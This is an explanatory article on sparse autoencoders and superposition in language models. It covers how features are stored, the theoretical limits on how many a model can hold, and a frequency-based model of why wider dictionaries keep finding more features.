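# Sparse dictionary learning for large language models: how many features there are and what finding them all would cost

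## What features and sparse autoencoders are

Sparse dictionary learning is a method for breaking the internal state of a neural network into parts. As a large language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. Dictionary learning rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned dictionary. Many of the entries have a meaning that a person can state. For example, one is active on Arabic script and another on DNA sequences. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that researchers train on the internal activity of a finished model. Dictionary learning is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal variables and the steps that connect them.

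Researchers would like the dictionary to be complete, because they cannot look up a property that has no entry. The size of a complete dictionary depends on how many properties the model represents and how the model fits them into a limited space.

### Activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds something to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes a simplified layer as

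r(ℓ + 1, t) = r(ℓ, t) + attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

where r(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and the other two terms are what the two parts of the layer add. This running sum is the residual stream. Every part of the model reads from it and writes to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers have added. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, and D stands for its length. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream, or from the units inside an MLP, its neurons.

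Most neurons are hard to interpret, though they seem like the natural units to study because each is a single number with a fixed place in the network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Part of the problem may just be the choice of axes, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with two neurons. If each neuron stores one property and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

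Researchers therefore look for directions instead. A feature is a property that the model represents, in the simplest case as one direction in the space of activations. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent meaningful concepts in this way, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) takes it as a starting assumption. If it is right, an activation is roughly the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. To read a feature back, researchers take the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The hypothesis does not fit every feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work on meaningful features with a more complicated geometry than one direction, such as a feature manifold,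 which takes a continuous range of values across several dimensions.

### Superposition

A space of D dimensions has room for at most D mutually perpendicular directions. If features had to be perpendicular, a dictionary of a few thousand entries would be enough for most models. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more than D features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Features represented this way interfere with one another, because a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

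A case with two dimensions and three features is small enough to compute by hand. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* has an everyday version, three colours in a space with only two dimensions, and Shi and colleagues work through the geometry. Place three directions of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The inner product of any two of them is −0.5. The stored vector h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Reading feature 1 then gives

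w₁ · h = x₁ − 0.5 x₂ − 0.5 x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the true strengths. The first term is the value one wants and the other two are cross-talk. After the reading comes a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone.

| Features active at strength 1 | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
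| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The result is exact when one feature is active, because all the cross-talk is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, each reads as half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the stored vector is the same as if none were active, so no readout method could recover which case occurred.

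Rare features can share space with few readout errors because they are seldom active at the same time. If each of the three is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then about 2.9% of tokens have exactly one active feature and about 0.03% have two or more. The readout is therefore wrong on about 1% of the tokens with at least one active feature. If each feature were active half the time, it would be wrong on 57% of them.

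The ReLU also helps recover features. Shi and colleagues consider two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of each feature's variance, but the best linear readout never recovers more than half.

Small networks, at least, learn to store more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports experiments on small ReLU networks with synthetic data, where the experimenters knew every feature in advance and could control its sparsity. When features were common, the network gave the most important ones their own perpendicular dimensions and did not store the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them than it had dimensions, in overlapping directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of model to distinguish storing some of the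 features from storing all of them. If a network represents no more features than it has dimensions, their directions can be perpendicular. If it represents more, the directions must overlap, and the network may still leave some features out. Because a model can drop features, counting the properties present in the text does not give the number of features in the model.

### The sparse autoencoder

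In the toy example the three directions are given. For a trained language model, researchers have only the activations, and from these they must work out both the directions and which of them are active on each token. They can recover a long list of strengths from a much shorter vector only because nearly all the strengths are zero. Even so, the exact version of the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for solving it in general.

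A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an approximate method for sparse dictionary learning that takes relatively little compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to more powerful iterative methods partly because it can train on billions of activations. They also worried that a very strong solver might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have similar abilities. This argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues point out that later researchers adopted it without testing it.

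In the form that Templeton and colleagues use, with simpler letters, the SAE consists of an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

Here x is an activation, a vector of length D. The SAE has N learned units, called latents, indexed by i from 1 to N, and N is the width of the dictionary. The encoder vector eᵢ, also of length D, is the pattern that latent i detects, and the bias bᵢ is a scalar. When bᵢ is negative, the match between eᵢ and x must exceed |bᵢ| before the latent fires, which screens out weak cross-talk. The value fᵢ(x) is how strongly latent i fires on x. In the decoder, dᵢ is the direction that latent i contributes, c is a constant vector of length D, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

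The loss has two terms. The first, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies the strength of each active latent by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its direction, then adds up the results and multiplies the sum by λ, a number the researcher sets. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. Training adjusts e, b, d and c to lower the loss over a large sample of activations, without any labels for what the latents should mean.

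Zhao explains why a sparsity penalty might help an SAE find meaningful directions. Without the penalty, if two latents are always active together, one can rotate their directions within the plane they span and reconstruct just as well, so neither direction is special. If most activations use only one of the two, nearly every rotation makes the code less sparse, so the penalty favors the original pair. The method fails when two features always occur together in the sample, because there is then no basis for separating them. Zhao therefore treats an SAE as a proposal for a set of coordinates rather than the discovery of a unique set.

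An SAE is large because it needs two vectors of length D for every latent. With N latents, the encoder and decoder together have 2 × D × N weights, plus N + D biases that add little to the total. For D = 512 and N = 4,096, this comes to about 4.2 million parameters. Bricken and colleagues considered a case closer to a large model, with an MLP layer of width 10,000 and a dictionary 100 times as wide, and calculated that the SAE for that one layer would have about 20 billion parameters.

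Most later changes to the design concern how it enforces sparsity. With the L1 penalty above, training can lower the loss by shrinking the strengths of latents that are correctly active, so the SAE underestimates them. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents on each token, so the researcher can set the number directly. Some tokens may need more latents than others, so BatchTopK selects the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens and fixes only the average number per token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and values below it become zero, while the loss penalizes the number of active latents instead of their total strength. All of these variants keep the decoder and the squared error, and the parameter count stays close to 2 × D × N.

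### Measures, and what the latents stand for

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, calculated as one minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. A researcher can improve either at the expense of the other by changing λ, so a figure for one means little without the other. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

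A latent is dead if it doesn't fire on any token in a large sample, and alive if it fires at least once. The number of dead latents therefore depends on the sample, which matters when studying the rarest features. Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens, and Bricken and colleagues used 100 million examples. A latent for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually look dead in a sample of 10 million tokens and alive in one of 100 million.

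The number of alive latents is still not the number of features. A latent is a unit of the SAE, a feature is something the language model represents, and a concept is something a person can name, such as Arabic script. In one dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, latent 3450 fires mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent does not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent specific to Arabic script fires instead. This concept therefore has more than one latent, and the latents alone don't show whether the language model has one feature here, several, or a continuous family of them.

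Much of the literature calls latents "features", and a reported count of millions of features is nearly always a count of latents. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. According to Shi and colleagues, the team behind it warned that many latents probably overlap and that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

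### From a one-layer model to millions of latents

Dictionary learning is older than its use on language models. Bricken and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues, who applied it to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer, using a dictionary with fewer entries than dimensions. They credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on the sparse autoencoder and using it to find an overcomplete dictionary, one with more entries than dimensions, and note parallel results by Cunningham and colleagues.

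Their own study, which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2023, set the pattern for much of what followed. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the researchers examined one with 4,096 most closely. It had 168 dead latents and another 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million. A human rater scored how well an explanation fitted each latent or neuron, without knowing which of the two it was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis. The median latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The sample was only 162 latents and neurons in all, and the rater was one of the authors.

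The clear meanings might still have come from the text rather than the model. To test this, the team shuffled the language model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They also trained a second language model from a different random start. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other model's dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Both results suggest that the latents reflect something the model has learned, although a median of 0.72 means that many latents had no good match.

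Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the MLP's contribution the dictionary captured by replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. The reconstruction preserved 79% of that contribution with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072, so cutting the missing part from 21% to 5.5% took 32 times as many latents. The team expected a long tail of features, with each further gain needing more latents than the last.

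Wider dictionaries also had several latents for what a narrower one covered with a single latent, a pattern called feature splitting. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. One of the wider dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. This splitting occurred even though the team had chosen a one-layer model partly because it probably has few features.

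Bricken and colleagues offered two interpretations of this. There may be a definite set of true features, often in tight clusters, which a small dictionary summarizes coarsely, so the dictionary's exact width matters less than one might think. Or some features may be manifolds, which no finite list of directions describes uniquely, and then the "correct number of features" may not be well defined. Many features are probably so rare that an SAE would have to be trained on a substantial part of the language model's training text to learn them. Bricken and colleagues thought it plausible that training the SAE could become more expensive than training the model itself.

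Dictionaries grew quickly. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, and Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized production model at the time. The larger dictionary is 256 times as wide as the widest one from October 2023, but Templeton and colleagues still described their collection of latents as incomplete. It is still unclear how many features a large model represents, if that number is well defined, and how much compute, memory, data and labelling it would take to find them.

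## Theoretical limits on how many features a model can hold

The number of features a model can hold is limited in three ways. Only so many directions fit into a space, only so many features can be active at once before their sum becomes unreadable, and a network needs parameters to compute each feature. These limits are upper bounds for a suitable arrangement of features, and a trained model may hold far fewer. Below, M is the number of features, since N already stands for the number of latents in a dictionary.

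### Directions that fit into a space

The overlap of two directions of length 1 is the absolute value of their inner product, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel. If a model can tolerate overlaps up to a limit e, the standard way to find how many directions fit into D dimensions is to draw them at random. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the proof.

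Each direction gets D entries, and a coin toss makes each entry either 1/√D or −1/√D, so every direction has length exactly 1. The inner product of two such directions is the average of D random signs. It is usually about 1/√D in size, or 0.01 for D = 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of this kind, limits the chance of a large value:

P(overlap > e) ≤ 2 exp(−D e² / 2)

M directions form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair exceeds the limit is less than

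M² exp(−D e² / 2)

If this number is at most 1, some draw has no bad pair, which proves that a suitable arrangement exists. Solving for M gives

M ≤ exp(D e² / 4)

| Overlap limit e, with D = 10,000 | Directions that the formula guarantees |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 520 |
| 0.1 | about 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.2 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

The first row is useless because 10,000 perpendicular directions fit into the same space with no overlap. The second row is far above the width of any dictionary described so far. Doubling the tolerated overlap accounts for the difference between the rows, so the formula gives no single number for a model of a given size. The result is also sensitive to D. With e = 0.1 and 5,000 dimensions, the guarantee drops to about 270,000 directions.

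The requirement behind the formula is strict, since even one pair among billions that overlaps too much counts as failure. By the same inequality, each of a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions overlaps by more than 0.05 with at most about seven others on average, which a model could probably tolerate.

A cleverer arrangement of directions can't do enormously better. Under the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, the largest overlap among M directions in D dimensions is at least √((M − D)/(D(M − 1))). For a million directions in 10,000 dimensions, this is just under 0.01. For larger collections, Garg and colleagues use a theorem of Noga Alon to show that D must grow at least in proportion to ln M / (e² ln(1/e)) to keep every overlap within e. The exponent D e² / 4 is therefore within a constant and a factor of ln(1/e) of the best possible.

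Features can also be readable when their directions are far from perpendicular. A model writes a feature along one direction and may read it along another, and interference depends only on how much one feature's reading direction overlaps with the other features' writing directions. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the writing directions point nearly the same way and every feature is still readable. They start from near-perpendicular directions, then add one large vector to all the writing directions and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the reading directions. If the writing and reading vectors must all have lengths close to 1, this construction fails and the directions must again be nearly perpendicular. For sparse autoencoders, this means that two decoder directions can overlap heavily without the latents interfering, because the latents are read along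 the encoder directions.

### Recovering the features that are active

An activation contains all the active features at once, so small overlaps between their directions add up. If k features are active at strengths of up to 1 and every overlap is below e, the interference when reading one feature can approach k × e. With k = 100 and e = 0.1, the interference can approach 10, ten times the strongest possible signal, so features may be unreadable even if 7 × 10¹⁰ directions fit into the space.

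Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering a long sparse list from a few measurements, has a more favorable result. Candès, Tao, Donoho and others proved in 2006 that a number of dimensions proportional to

k ln(M/k)

is enough to recover every combination of up to k active features exactly. The recovery method looks at all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest total strength. With k = 100, the expression is about 1,150 for 10 million features and 1,610 for a billion. A hundredfold increase in the number of features raises the requirement by 40%. Doubling k to 200, with 10 million features, raises it by 88%, to about 2,160.

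The logarithm appears because the number of bits needed to specify a few active features grows slowly with the number of candidates. It takes about 1,800 bits to specify which 100 of 10 million features are active, and about 2,470 bits for 100 of a billion. A vector of 10,000 entries can carry 10,000 bits even if each entry has only two distinguishable values. The size of the activation therefore hardly limits the total number of features, though it strongly limits how many can be active at once.

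However, the next layer of a model starts by taking inner products, which is a linear readout, rather than running an optimization to find which features are active. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a model needs if one fixed linear map must read every feature to within an error t, whichever k features are active. Keeping every overlap below t/k is sufficient, because even the worst possible sum then stays below t. Putting e = t/k into the formula for random directions gives D = 4k² ln M / t², which grows with the square of k.

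Their main result is that the square is nearly unavoidable. The proof starts from a table of overlaps between every reading direction and every writing direction. All the vectors have D entries, so the table has rank at most D, meaning that at most D of its rows are independent. By Alon's theorem, a table with values near 1 on the diagonal and only small values elsewhere needs a high rank. If D is too small, some pair of features must therefore interfere, both in the full set and in every sufficiently large subset. With so many interfering pairs, some feature must have at least 2k others that disturb its reading. At least k of those push the reading in the same direction, so an input that activates exactly k of them produces an error above t. Garg and colleagues extend the bound to readouts with a bias and an activation function, the form of a standard SAE encoder.

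The proof depends on a malicious input, and ordinary text may seldom supply one. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes a set of active features and draws the directions at random. The interference terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically √(k/D) in size. Without other noise, the number of dimensions that suffices for all M readings to be within t, except with probability q, is

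D = (2k / t²) ln(2M / q)

This is also linear in k. The table compares the three requirements for k = 100. The last two rows use t = 0.5, which is enough to tell a feature of strength 1 from an inactive one, and the middle row also uses q = 1%.

| Readout | Formula | 10 million features | 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization, every input | k ln(M/k), times a constant | 1,150 | 1,610 |
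| One linear map, typical input | (2k/t²) ln(2M/q) | 17,100 | 20,800 |
| One linear map, every input | (4k²/t²) ln M | 2.6 million | 3.3 million |

The worst-case requirement far exceeds an activation length of 10,000, while the typical-case requirement is only about twice that length. A model may also tolerate a few errors. With D = 10,000 and k = 100 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.1. If it follows a normal distribution, about three of 10 million features will wrongly read above 0.5 on each token, as will about 290 of a billion. With only 50 features active, the billion-feature model makes fewer than one such error per thousand tokens. With 300 active, close to the upper limit on active latents in the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, nearly 20,000 of the 10 million features would wrongly read above 0.5 on each token.

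These figures assume random directions and equal strengths. Vompa checked the normal approximation in simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, and found that it matched the observed failure rate more closely as failures became rarer. A trained model may give similar directions to features that tend to occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December". The overlap helps on most text but hurts on unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July".

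The difference between the first row and the other two may also matter for dictionary learning. Vompa points out that a standard SAE encoder reads features in one linear step followed by a threshold, whereas transformers can in principle run an iterative sparse recovery method over several layers. A language model could therefore use features packed too densely for a standard SAE to read. Nobody has shown that language models pack their features this densely, but if they do, making a standard SAE wider won't always be enough to recover them.

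### What small networks learn to store

All these arrangements are designed or drawn at random, and training may not find anything like them. *Toy Models of Superposition* is the standard experiment on this question, and its small networks stored more features as the features became rarer. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the network compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h = Wx and rebuilds the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction used both to write feature i into h and to read it back. The experimenters varied how often features were active and how heavily the loss counted errors on each one.

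The features that shared dimensions formed regular shapes. Some pairs pointed in opposite directions, and larger groups formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, often in separate blocks perpendicular to one another. The experimenters measured how much of a dimension each feature occupied with the quantity

‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. For a triangle of unit vectors, each pair has an inner product of −0.5, so the value is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. It is 1/2 for an opposite pair, 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon. The values can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. A pentagon, the densest of these four, therefore holds 2.5 features per dimension.

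That is a long way from billions, but small networks can't test the exponential formula, which guarantees only a single direction at D = 100 and e = 0.1. The experiments show when sharing dimensions reduces error despite the interference. Suppose two independent features, each active with probability p and strength 1, must be stored in one dimension. Keeping one and dropping the other gives an average squared error of p. Pointing them in opposite directions gives 2p², because errors occur only when both are active. At p = 1%, sharing makes the error 50 times smaller. Scherlis and colleagues, whose analysis Shi and colleagues also review, derived a threshold for a related model: features of intermediate importance share dimensions when their kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution is dominated by rare large values, exceeds 3. A feature that is zero most of the time and normally distributed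 otherwise has a kurtosis of 3/p, so rare features easily exceed this threshold.

The loss and data also affect the geometry. With a quadratic activation, large blocks of shared features replace the small polygons, and correlated features can form clusters or rings. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that if a model packs its features densely, its loss should fall in proportion to 1/width. On open-weight language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Their analysis treats each token as a feature and examines the model's output layer. It supports dense packing there but does not count the features elsewhere in the network.

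### Computing with stored features

Storing a feature is easier than computing it. A layer computes new features from those in its input. For example, a feature for Java code should be active only when the features for "Java" and "programming" both are. If the two input features are either 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute this AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of M features this way takes M(M − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for a thousand features.

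Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a method that needs far fewer neurons when inputs are sparse. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the input features and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of a pair of features, they average the neurons connected to both. Other active features sometimes activate these neurons too, but the error stays small when few features are active and there are many neurons to average over. If each input feature has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of ln M. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √M according to the paper's theorem, although the abstract gives the weaker bound M^(2/3).

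Those rates omit large factors. Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor in the first case, log₂⁸ M, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. That is a twentieth of the 5 × 10¹¹ neurons needed to give each pair its own neuron. However, the full requirement also includes an unspecified constant and grows as the permitted error shrinks, so the rate alone doesn't give a practical neuron count. The construction also covers only one layer. For deeper computation, Hänni and colleagues insert layers that clean up accumulated errors, and they state that a network of width D can then imitate sparse logical circuits of width about D^1.5. Shi and colleagues describe the supporting argument as a proof sketch.

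A ceiling on computation comes from counting parameters. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider one architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of M pairwise ANDs, depending on how its parameters are set. For a fixed collection of pairs there are M! possible orders. Each order is a different function and needs a different setting of the parameters, so most settings take at least log₂(M!) bits to write down, which is about M(log₂ M − 1.44). If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with an n × n weight matrix and a fixed number of bits per weight, it has about n² bits to spend. It follows that

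M ≤ constant × n² / log n

A similar bound holds when the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed fraction of the test inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with about √M log M neurons and M log² M parameters.

If n = 10,000 and each weight carries two usable bits, one weight matrix has 2 × 10⁸ bits. That is enough to specify about 9 million ANDs, compared with the 7 × 10¹⁰ directions that fit into an activation of the same length. At the same rate, a model with 100 billion parameters has 2 × 10¹¹ bits. If each feature takes 20 to 30 bits, this is enough to specify several billion computed features, or tens of billions if all 16 bits of a typical weight were usable. On this reasoning, the parameter count limits the number of features much sooner than the geometry does.

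Even so, these results for logic tasks apply only loosely to language models. The bound applies to an architecture that must handle a whole family of tasks, and one particular function can need a far smaller network. The method of Hänni and colleagues computes more ANDs than the formula would allow for its width. This doesn't contradict the bound, because "all pairs" is a single task and leaves nothing to specify. Much of the network size needed for the family comes from the order of the outputs. When Adler and Shavit drop the order and allow some errors, they can prove only that the number of bits grows in proportion to M. Their near-optimal network assumes at most two active inputs, and extending it to v active inputs multiplies its size by a factor that includes 2^v, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 active features.

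They also sketch how the argument might extend to language models. If training on differently shuffled versions of a text always produced different functions, the parameters would need enough bits to tell those functions apart. They leave this unproven, but their abstract calls the number of parameters a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. The proof supports an upper limit on the number of features for certain tasks, and a trained model may use many more bits per feature than the minimum.

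Experiments on small networks suggest that training does not automatically find efficient shared circuits. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage came from an unintended linear mixing of the features into the target, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task. With squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features, though its outputs were about a fifth too small. Shi and colleagues, who review all three studies, note that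 these results come from one simple task. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also reports that a toy model of the all-pairs AND problem did not approach Adler and Shavit's limits, but the experiment restricted only the number of neurons and left parameters plentiful.

Counting the features that can be read from a network may also overstate how many the network uses. Hänni and colleagues proved that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, a linear readout can recover each pairwise AND of its sparse inputs with small error. These ANDs are readable even though the layer is untrained and no later layer depends on them.

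## A frequency model of what larger dictionaries find

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses feature frequency to explain why a wider SAE keeps finding more features and which ones it finds next. Limits on what a model could hold don't explain either of these. Training lowers the average loss over many tokens, so an SAE with few latents gets the lowest loss by using them for features that occur often. A wider SAE has latents left over for rarer features.

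### One latent for each feature

Suppose that feature i is active on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and that the SAE spends nᵢ of its N latents on it. Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on that feature when it is active, counting both the squared error and the sparsity penalty. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. The total loss is then a sum with a separate term for each feature:

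Loss = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σᵢ nᵢ = N

This turns training into a budgeting problem, in which the only decision is how many latents each feature gets.

In the simplest case, every feature is discrete, meaning it is either absent or present at strength 1. When a feature is present but has no latent, the SAE fails to reconstruct it and the loss is 1. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs the feature and the loss is only the sparsity penalty λ. More latents for the same feature don't reduce the loss further. The first latent therefore reduces the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), which is largest for the most frequent features, so the best allocation gives one latent to each of the N most frequent.

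The loss that remains comes from the features left out, apart from the penalty that the SAE always pays. Number the features from most to least frequent and suppose that their frequencies follow a power law:

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+a)

where a is a positive number. Adding up the frequencies of all features after the Nth gives approximately N^−a / a, so the avoidable loss falls as N^−a. Halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many latents. That is 4 times as many at a = 0.5, about 8 times at a = 0.34 and about 20,000 times at a = 0.07.

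The frequencies fall faster than the loss. At a = 0.5, a feature at 100 times the rank is 1,000 times rarer. Chris Olah gives a possible example of such rare features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A dictionary with 13 million latents had some for San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least 100 times as many features, and called the rare ones a kind of dark matter. This argument assumes that the model has a separate feature for each place it knows, but it might represent some places as combinations of more common features.

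Frequency alone determines the order only because every feature in this example has the same strength. The squared error from missing a feature grows with the square of its strength, so capturing a feature twice as strong reduces the error about as much as capturing one four times as frequent. With an L1 penalty, a feature whose strength is always below λ/2 never gets a latent at any width, because the added penalty would exceed the reduction in reconstruction error.

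Training follows the plan only loosely. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated synthetic data from 800 known features in ten groups of 80, with the nth group 1/n as frequent as the first. They trained a TopK SAE with 80 latents on this data. The best plan for discrete features would put all 80 latents on the most frequent group. Instead, the number of latents per group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency to the power 1.4, which gives about 38 latents to the most frequent group and one or two to the least frequent. The matching method assigned every latent to some feature even if the match was poor, so these numbers overstate how many features the SAE recovered. Still, latents generally went to common features before rare ones, and Templeton and colleagues found a similar order among concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

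### Where the power law might come from

Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark (2023) had already used the same mathematics to explain how language models improve with size. They proposed that a network learns discrete skills, which they called quanta, in order of how often they are useful. If these frequencies follow a power law, the network's error also falls as a power law as the network grows. In the SAE version, features replace quanta and latents replace network capacity.

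The power law is an assumption of the quanta model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives one from percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when neighboring points on a grid are linked at random. The points stand for possible inputs, and a link means that the same rule works for both neighbors. All the clusters are small when there are few links, and one giant cluster dominates when there are many. At the threshold between the two, clusters of every size occur and their sizes follow a power law. For a grid of six or more dimensions, the size of the cluster at rank i is proportional to 1/i², so a = 1.

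Brill argues that useful datasets should lie near the threshold, because data far below it look random and data far above it are very hard to learn from. This is plausible, but the theory doesn't require it. The experiments support only the mathematics, because they used a form of nearest-neighbor regression on simulated clusters, and the model was given each point's cluster.

Two well-known studies of language models found smaller exponents, 0.07 and 0.34, for how error falls as the number of parameters grows. Michaud and colleagues suggest, very speculatively, that a may lie in that range. However, Brill considers the possibility that a network's capacity grows in proportion to the length of its activation vector rather than its number of parameters. A true exponent of 1 would then appear as 0.387 when measured against parameters, which is close to 0.34. The same measurement is therefore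 compatible with both a = 0.34 and a = 1, which imply very different numbers of latents.

The budgeting problem also assumes unlimited training data. Brill analyzes the case of limited data, and the reasoning also applies to SAEs. A feature has to appear in the training sample at least about once before an SAE can learn it, so the number of features an SAE could learn from T tokens grows as T^(1/(1+a)). Increasing that number 100-fold takes 1,000 times as many tokens at a = 0.5 and 10,000 times as many at a = 1.

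### Features that absorb many latents

A discrete feature needs only one latent. A feature manifold can go on using more, because it takes a continuous range of values and extra latents can fit that range more closely. Suppose that the loss on every feature falls as Lᵢ(n) = n^−b. If feature i already has nᵢ latents, one more lowers the total loss by about

b pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+b)

In the best allocation, this saving is the same for every feature that has latents. If it weren't, moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. It follows that

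nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+b)) ∝ i^−g, with g = (1 + a)/(1 + b)

Let F be the number of features found. The last of them gets about one latent, so nᵢ = (F/i)^g, and adding up the latents gives

N = F^g × (1 + 2^−g + 3^−g + … + F^−g)

If b is larger than a, then g is less than 1 and the sum in brackets grows in proportion to F^(1−g). N is then proportional to F, so the SAE keeps finding new features at a steady rate and the loss falls as N^−a, as it did for discrete features.

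If b is smaller than a, then g is greater than 1 and the sum approaches a constant. In that case

F ∝ N^((1+b)/(1+a))

and the loss falls as N^−b. The number of features found grows more slowly than the number of latents, because most of the new latents go to manifolds that the SAE has already found. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological.

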